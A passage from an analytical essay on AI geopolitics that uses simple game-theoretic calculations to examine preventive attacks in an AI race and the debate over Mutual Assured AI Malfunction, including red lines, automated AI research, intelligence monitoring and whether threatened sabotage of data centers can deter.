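If the disaster caused a loss of 200 instead of 100, the first value in the top row would stay at 20 and the second would rise to 220. A worse disaster therefore widens the region without discouraging anyone.

Tan assumes that the second mover gets almost nothing because the first will dominate in every field. In the table, when the second mover's share is 40 percent, the prize has to be five times as valuable before anyone deploys, and above about 45 percent the suicide region disappears. But the region is still wide at 25 percent, so the problem can arise even when the second mover gets something.

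The result also depends on the rival deploying if the player waits. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* models the choice before a race begins. In that model, as Tan describes it, restraint by both sides can be stable if the expected harm from unsafe AI exceeds the advantage of going first. The two models differ mainly in whether the players can still choose not to race.

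Tan's players race each other but never attack, so his model is only indirect evidence about preventive war. His comparison with a nuclear standoff is more relevant. In a standoff, a state can avoid the disaster by holding back, so fear of the disaster restrains it. With the figures above, a first strike would be worthwhile only if the prize exceeded 120, or 220 if the disaster were twice as bad. An attack on a nuclear-armed rival's data centers resembles the standoff more than the race, because it could provoke retaliation that waiting would avoid. The comparison fails if a government believes that its rival's AI will destroy it even if it waits.

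### Why there may be no obvious moment to strike

A rival that has no clear final step to watch for has no clear occasion to attack. Suppose it sees a 5 percent chance that each new training run will give the other state the power to dominate it. Given the losses used earlier, an attack is justified only if that chance is above 10 percent, so the rival allows the run, and then the next one. After ten such runs, the chance that at least one has given the other state that power is about 40 percent. A farsighted government would take the later runs into account, but it would still have to persuade its generals and allies that attacking this particular data center was worth a war.

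This reduces the chance of a deliberate attack without making the rival any safer. A nuclear gap, by contrast, can let a rival wait with some confidence that it will notice the final step. A rival that holds off because it never finds the right moment to attack may grow more afraid with each new model, and a sudden advance could then persuade it that it has waited too long. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become especially likely if the other side's leading systems were clearly improving themselves in a rapid cycle. That would be the nearest AI equivalent to a nuclear program on the verge of success, though the warning might come very late.

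Leads in AI may also be short. Delaney notes that China might expect to catch up quickly or steal the weights of American models, and so would have little need to attack. In the earlier example, a state loses 3.6 if it falls from half of the prize to a tenth forever, but only about 0.4 if it falls behind for one year. The exception is when the leader can turn a brief lead into a permanent one, for instance by sabotaging its rivals' projects. A shortage of chips might also keep China behind even if it had the same models.

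Nuclear retaliation is a stronger reason for restraint. If a war in Powell's basic model destroyed 30 percent of the prize instead of 20, the declining state would get 3.5 by attacking and at least 3.7 by waiting, however weak it became, because even a much stronger rival would leave it something to avoid so destructive a war. A nuclear war would destroy far more than 30 percent. This protection would fail if AI let the stronger state disarm its rival with little damage to itself, but such an attack would be extremely hard to carry out with confidence.

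Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States or China would start a war over research that looks harmless, particularly while policymakers regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they point out that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. Leaders might do so again if they thought a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Even a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could make them quicker to use force in a crisis.

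One way to reduce the danger is to make AI projects harder to destroy. The RAND report, as Clark describes it, recommends dispersed and hardened data centers with spare capacity, so that a project does not depend on a few vulnerable sites and an attack would achieve less. But construction takes time, and a rival already considering an attack would have a reason to strike before the work was finished.

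The pressure to attack early is probably most dangerous when two states are already close to war. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race could help turn a crisis in Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, into a war. Delaney thinks attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish once fighting over Taiwan had begun. A Chinese commander would then have to justify adding data centers to a list of targets, but not starting a war. If he could not tell whether the United States was already using the models inside to help plan attacks, he would have little reason to spare the data centers.

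## Whether threatened sabotage can deter when no clear line is crossed

A government that fears a rival's AI project could threaten to sabotage it, hoping the threat alone makes the rival hold back. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on such threats. They can work only if holding back makes the rival safer from sabotage, but the rival may be unable to show that it has held back if there is no visible stage short of a weapon at which to stop.

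### The feared bid and the threatened response

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) worry in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state might try to develop superintelligence alone and use it to gain lasting power over everyone else. They expect rivals to feel threatened, because the state could subdue them if it kept control of the system and might endanger everybody if it lost control. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and a state that foresaw this would not start.

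The most feared route to dominance is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research and development without human involvement and design their own successors. If this made research ten times faster, a developer could make a decade of progress in a year. A three-month lead would then equal two and a half years of work at the old pace.

A worried state's threatened responses would begin with spying and covert sabotage, and could escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers and finally wider hostilities. Starting with the mildest responses gives the target several chances to back down before a war.

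Hendrycks and colleagues think states would have to work to maintain the arrangement. Each side should explain in advance how it would escalate, so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a general war. Governments would also discuss which projects they consider intolerable, and build data centers far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos. They would avoid fortifying these sites heavily, since a rival might take that as preparation for a bid for AI dominance. Inspections, some assisted by AI, would help distinguish a dangerous project from a data center that serves ordinary customers.

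*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM as the situation the leading AI powers are already in, then recommends ways to stabilize it. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by the same writers, instead predicts that MAIM "will become the default regime" as nations recognize the danger. Delaney separates the prediction from the recommendation, because a person could expect this kind of sabotage and still think it a terrible way to manage AI.

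MAIM has little support as a description of the present. Mazarr finds that neither Washington nor Beijing seems to think in these terms so far. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, and most reports on Chinese officials suggest they see a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. MAIM could still be sound as a recommendation if leaders later become more afraid.

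### Why stopping has to bring safety

Suppose a state will suffer sabotage with probability a if it stops short of a bid for dominance, and with probability b if it proceeds. Sabotage would cost it L, and proceeding would bring it G more than stopping if nobody interfered. Stopping is then worth −aL on average, and proceeding is worth G − bL. The threat deters the state only if

(b − a) × L > G

A state deciding whether to proceed compares the chance of being punished if it proceeds with the chance of being punished if it stops, so a high chance of punishment for proceeding is not enough to deter it. The table illustrates the promise that Schelling described, using invented figures and a gain of 20.

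| Chance of sabotage if the state stops (a) | Chance if it proceeds (b) | Loss from sabotage (L) | (b − a) × L | Does the threat deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 100 | 50 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 100 | 10 | No |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 100 | 10 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 190 | 19 | No |

A larger threat does little to deter a state if stopping barely reduces its risk of sabotage. If the probability of sabotage is 0.5 when the state stops (a) and 0.6 when it continues (b), the loss from sabotage would have to exceed 200 before the state held back. At that level, even a state that stopped would expect to lose more than 100, which would give it a strong reason to fortify its data centers or attack first. If the two probabilities were equal, no threatened loss would be large enough to make the state stop.

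A nuclear threshold state can lower its chance of being attacked by visibly leaving weapons work undone. Without a similarly visible sign of restraint, a state with a frontier AI model looks much the same whether it has stopped or not. Its rival may have to attack both kinds of state or neither, so stopping does less to reduce a state's chance of being attacked.

Both probabilities also depend on the rival's intelligence. Suppose sabotage succeeds three times in four, and the rival's agencies raise the alarm about 80 percent of dangerous projects and 20 percent of harmless ones. Then b is 0.6, a is 0.15, and the threat outweighs a gain of up to 45. Now suppose the rival fears missing a dangerous project, so it reacts to weaker signs and raises the alarm about 95 percent of dangerous projects and 75 percent of harmless ones. It attacks both kinds of project more often, but its threat now outweighs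 a gain of at most 15.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for deterrence. Three concern the red line, the act that triggers the threatened response. A state must be unable to do the unwanted thing without crossing the line, the defender must be able to monitor it, and both sides must understand where it is. The other four are that the defender can carry out its threat, that it is willing to, that the threatened harm exceeds the gain, and that the state being threatened responds to incentives. MIRI considers the red lines MAIM's main weakness. But none of the seven requires the defender to spare a state that stops, so a threat could meet all of them and still fail.

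### Where governments might draw the line

Outsiders would be able to see when a useful red line had been crossed and have enough time to respond. The line would also stay clear of ordinary commercial work, so that a state could carry on with its civilian AI without appearing to have crossed it.

| Candidate line | Can a rival see it? | Does it leave time to respond? | Is it distinct from commercial work? |
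|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of training compute | Often, from large clusters | Yes, if the rival notices before the run ends | No |
| A dangerous skill | Only with access to the model or honest test results | Very little, because the model already exists | No |
| Fully automated AI research | Mainly from inside the developer | Disputed | In principle, but the change is gradual |
| A declared bid for dominance | Yes, if a state declares one | Possibly | Yes, but a state has good reason not to declare it |

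Training compute is the most visible measure, but it can lead observers to overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing to superintelligence, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. They might also miss a real advance that needed few chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek spent considerably less than its American competitors on its R1 model, and senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said its release in January 2025 had surprised them.

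MIRI would draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. Outsiders could monitor this more easily, and a state without the necessary chips could hardly be close to superintelligence. But the state would also have to give up much of the commercial value of AI, so it would gain more by crossing the line. Suppose the gain rose from 20 to 60. With b at 0.6 and a at 0.1, the threat would no longer deter, because it outweighs gains only up to 50. If the clearer line raised b to 0.8 and lowered a to 0.05, the threat would outweigh gains up to 75 and deter again. An earlier line therefore has to be much clearer to offset the larger gain from crossing it.

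A line drawn at a dangerous capability would be closer to what rivals fear. According to MIRI, the appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* names highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research as critical capabilities. But a foreign government would have to judge these capabilities from outside, when even developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws. Developers can also make a finished model considerably more capable with further training or better tools.

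Such a line would also cover commercial products. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as critically capable of cyberattacks and sells a restricted version of it to the public. If rivals treated that capability as a bid for dominance, they would have grounds to sabotage a company over a product on general sale. If they exempted it because of the restrictions, they would have to trust restrictions that the company can change without telling them.

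### Automated research as a red line

Hendrycks prefers a line at automated AI research. In a post quoted by MIRI, his example is thousands of AIs doing fully automated research, which he thinks would probably take months to produce superintelligence and would be "discernible and disruptable through sabotage". This line limits how a state uses AI rather than which models it has, so a state could in principle keep selling AI services and leave the research to people. Of the candidate lines, this one is closest to the nuclear distinction between making reactor fuel and building a bomb.

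MIRI objects that this is almost the last moment at which anyone could respond. It compares the situation to a very short nuclear breakout time, because a state could move quickly from an acceptable use, such as ordinary automated programming, to a decisive weapon, something like a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. Rivals would so need very precise monitoring and would have to act almost at once.

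In September 2025, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, answered this and other criticisms in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025). They write that most projections expect a recursion to take months to years to produce superintelligence, not days or weeks. If it turned out to be too fast, they add, states could use the same inspections to enforce an earlier line. The argument about timing depends on a forecast about something that has never happened. The argument for an earlier line is safer, but such a line would lose much of what made automated research an attractive choice, because earlier stages look more like ordinary work.

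The line is also hard to locate because developers can automate research gradually. A developer might first let models write code, then let them run experiments, and later let them choose which experiments to run. MIRI calls this "salami slicing", where each step is too small to justify an attack. Suppose AI does half of the research work now and 5 percentage points more each quarter. The developer would reach full automation in two and a half years, but each change would look much like the one before.

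The evidence on programming, which makes up much of the work in AI research, is consistent with this. The AI Security Institute estimates that the length of software tasks models can complete doubles every 4.2 months. That is about sevenfold growth in a year, but only about 39 percent between models released two months apart. The estimate doesn't show how near anyone is to automating a whole research program, because choosing questions and interpreting results are different skills from writing software. But if those skills improve just as gradually, there may be no single week in which assisted research becomes autonomous.

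Even if the line were sharp, it would be hard to tell from outside whether a company had crossed it. A data center where models design their successors contains the same equipment as one where engineers approve each step. Satellite images would not show the difference, though a spy who read the company's internal messages might learn it. The company could also keep a few people formally in charge who approved nearly everything the models proposed.

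### A bid that nobody declares

A state that intended to dominate the world would be unlikely to announce it, because the announcement would help its rivals. But companies do speak openly about one part of such a plan, using AI to speed up AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that a temporary lead might become a durable advantage because AI can help make smarter AI. They also quote OpenAI's Sam Altman on doing a decade of research in a year or a month. These statements show that the companies expect automated research to matter, but not that the American government intends to use the result against China.

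Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state's conduct can take the place of a declaration. If a state fortifies its AI projects, refuses inspection and carries on after milder sabotage, they think its rivals will have ample confirmation that it is belligerent. Rivals can at least see a refusal, but the state might have innocent reasons for it, because inspectors could learn military and commercial secrets, as Vaynman and Volpe argue. It might also fortify its data centers because criminals are trying to steal its models, or because a rival has just threatened sabotage.

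MIRI considers the proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* circular, because states would use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections but would need something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI suggests that a state could avoid this problem only by threatening broader targets, including ones unrelated to dangerous AI, and it doubts this would be wise. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states will not rush to accept inspections without a strong reason, and that the danger of sabotage gives them one. Their reply is plausible if both governments already want to end their exposure to attack, but less convincing if one of them thinks it is about to win.

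### Whether a vague line is enough

More broadly, Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need precise lines. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival seems to want to test the limit. Laws that use vague words like "reasonable" still restrain people. States could begin with vague lines and clarify them through continuing talks, or through mild sabotage that shows a rival it has gone too far.

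Delaney adds an example from air defense. It is unclear exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would shoot.

These examples are good evidence that a state can leave the upper limit vague. But in each case the other side has an obvious way to stay safe. A government can avoid nuclear retaliation for attacking the American power grid by not attacking it, and a Russian pilot can stay out of NATO airspace. In terms of the earlier calculation, a is close to zero even though b is uncertain.

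A state developing AI may have no obviously safe way to avoid sabotage short of stopping all frontier development, yet MAIM is supposed to let it continue with acceptable uses. If it keeps training better models for civilian customers, it may not know whether its rival considers this acceptable, and the rival may not know whether the models are really civilian. A vague line therefore raises the danger for states that comply as well as those that don't. Talks could reduce this problem if they established what each side will leave alone, which may matter more than agreeing on exactly what would trigger an attack.

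Milder sabotage may also fail as a warning. A company whose training run fails may blame its own software, and if it finds an intruder, it may not know which government sent him. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage can deter whether or not the victim can attribute it, since developers will still fear losing their work. They are right about the fear, but a developer that doesn't know who sabotaged it, or why, cannot tell what it should stop doing.

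### What intelligence agencies could find out

In September 1949, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles from the first Soviet nuclear test. Some senior officials in Washington still did not want to believe that the American monopoly had ended and needed further evidence, the Modern War Institute recounts. The first superintelligent system would release no such particles, so governments might recognize it only gradually and disagree for some time about whether it existed.

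Arnold gives four reasons why governments would struggle to follow a rival's progress:

- Chips and data centers are unreliable measures, since better algorithms or data can matter just as much.
- A breakthrough may come faster than an intelligence agency can report it and a government can decide what to do.
- The work is spread over many companies and sites. At least a dozen American laboratories develop frontier models.
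- Spying can itself cause a crisis, and the information that reveals how far a rival has come may also help the spy's own country catch up.

He thinks China can monitor American AI work more easily than the United States can monitor China's. American laboratories have been lax about security, while Chinese companies have close ties to their government, which faces few legal limits on watching its citizens for foreign spies. But leading Chinese firms publish the weights of many of their models, so Americans can examine those directly. A government could also spread false information to make its program look less advanced, which would protect it from sabotage until someone discovered the deception.

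Arnold worries that uncertainty would push both sides toward an early attack. Each side would expect its rival to strike if the rival thought it was close to superintelligence, so it would try to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor observation makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that states would spy on each other and prepare cyberattacks even without a theory of deterrence, and that MAIM at least adds communication and inspections.

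MAIM's defenders are right that abandoning the theory would not remove the fear behind it, but this is a weaker defence of the threats themselves. A government that has publicly promised to sabotage dangerous projects may feel obliged to act on weak evidence to avoid looking as if it was bluffing. Whether MAIM helps or harms therefore depends on whether governments adopt the inspections along with the threats, and the threats are much easier to adopt.

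Theft is an exception to the danger of spying. A reader who defended MAIM in the comments on an article by Wildeford and Delaney pointed out that stealing a model's weights is arguably a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. It may also be the least dangerous form, since the victim keeps its model and data centers, and the thief has less to fear from the victim. But while giving both countries the same powerful model reduces the danger that one will dominate the other, it doesn't reduce the danger that either might lose control of the model.

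### Whether sabotage would stop a project

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford of IAPS and his colleague Delaney doubt that the threats are believable. They argue that sabotage might fail because developers can rebuild data centers, move training elsewhere or spread it over several sites. The state carrying out the sabotage would also have to consider how the target might respond. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the first Trump administration said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders could therefore prefer the risk of an American advantage in AI to the risk of nuclear war.

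Hendrycks and Khoja reply that current AI projects are vulnerable. Data centers are large, hot and hard to put underground, security at most laboratories is poor, and a few suppliers make the most advanced equipment. Fixing this would take a long time and use resources a developer would rather spend on research. They add that critics mistake MAIM for a threat of retaliation, when its purpose is to disable a project before it succeeds. A state can sabotage a data center without having weapons that can survive a first strike.

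This answers some of Wildeford and Delaney's comparison with nuclear deterrence, but not their point about escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the American threat to answer cyberattacks with nuclear weapons as proof that vague threats deter, while Wildeford and Delaney cite it as a reason China might not dare to carry out sabotage. If the threat deters foreign hackers from attacking the power grid, it may also deter them from attacking data centers.

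A state that wanted to resist MAIM could use this. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States promises massive retaliation for sabotage, fortifies its AI projects and conceals their progress. They call the strategy risky and do not endorse it, but think it is not obviously riskier than MAIM without good coordination. In the earlier example, if a state that proceeds uses such measures to cut its chance of being sabotaged from 0.6 to 0.3, while a stays at 0.1, the threat no longer outweighs a gain of 20.

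MIRI questions how much sabotage can achieve. Developers watch training closely and can return to an earlier saved version when something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of the ones it could have. In two war games that MIRI's essay draws on, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the work but didn't end it. MIRI admits that a few games are a limited sample.

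Sabotage is a weak deterrent if it only takes away what a state hoped to gain. Suppose stopping brings complete safety, proceeding would gain the state 20, and a rival has a 60 percent chance of cancelling that gain without doing other harm. The state still gains 8 on average by proceeding, so it will proceed unless the attempt itself has drawbacks that outweigh that gain. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller similarly objected that a developer loses its program whether it halts or is attacked, so it may as well continue.

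To deter this state, its loss from sabotage, including the cancelled gain, would have to exceed about 33. A rival could inflict a loss that large by destroying chips or attacking targets outside AI. MIRI warns that such threats move from denying success to punishing the attempt, and that punishment is more likely to start a war. The same chips may also run hospitals' software and banks' customer services, so destroying them to stop one project could do a great deal of harm to civilians.

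Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM could be useful even against a state that refused to stop. The state would have to spend money on protection, which would slow its research, and it might choose methods that alarmed its rivals less than a recursion would. It would also reveal its intentions by continuing despite repeated warnings. This argument lowers the standard for success from preventing superintelligence to delaying it. A delay might be valuable if governments used the time to negotiate, but they could also use it to move their projects underground.

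### How far the nuclear comparison goes

MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, but Mazarr argues that it reverses that doctrine's logic. Nuclear peace in the Cold War depended on making a first strike useless, while MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first. He and his colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each government would watch the other with near paranoia and have no obvious threshold for when to act.

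They also doubted that either country could disable hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without nuclear weapons. And they argued that the threat of attack might make a developer hurry, because a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could then prevent the attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja use the nuclear parallel only as a teaching aid. They compare MAIM instead to American efforts to stop Iran from getting a bomb. That comparison helps them show that sabotage is feasible, since the strikes on Iran set its program back, but it is much less help in showing that a state that holds back will be spared, because Iran had not decided to build a weapon when it was attacked.

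The two sides also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and his colleagues called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the coercive act is the pursuit of total dominance, and that a state that sabotages it is defending itself. Training AI is now a normal business, and bombing a data center to stop it would be abnormal, but they expect attitudes to change as officials understand the danger. They compare this to mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. Their argument justifies sabotaging a project that really is a bid for dominance, but not attacking a commercial project by mistake, and mistakes are likely when the two look the same.

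The debate has continued since September 2025 without settling this point. Delaney accepts several of Hendrycks and Khoja's replies as counterarguments, including the value of vague lines and gradual escalation, but still lists the absence of a clear line among the reasons China might not act. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats MAIM as an example of technologists' hype about military AI. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* proposes a version of MAIM in which an international organization would control computing resources. That could make the line clearer, but it would require the cooperation that MAIM was meant to do without.

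Mazarr's own plan of mutual promises and resilience would disperse, conceal and fortify American data centers, whereas under MAIM, states would leave theirs exposed. If the United States moved its chips into scattered, hardened sites, Mazarr would expect an attack to become less tempting, while Hendrycks and Khoja would expect China to wonder whether the United States had begun a bid for dominance.
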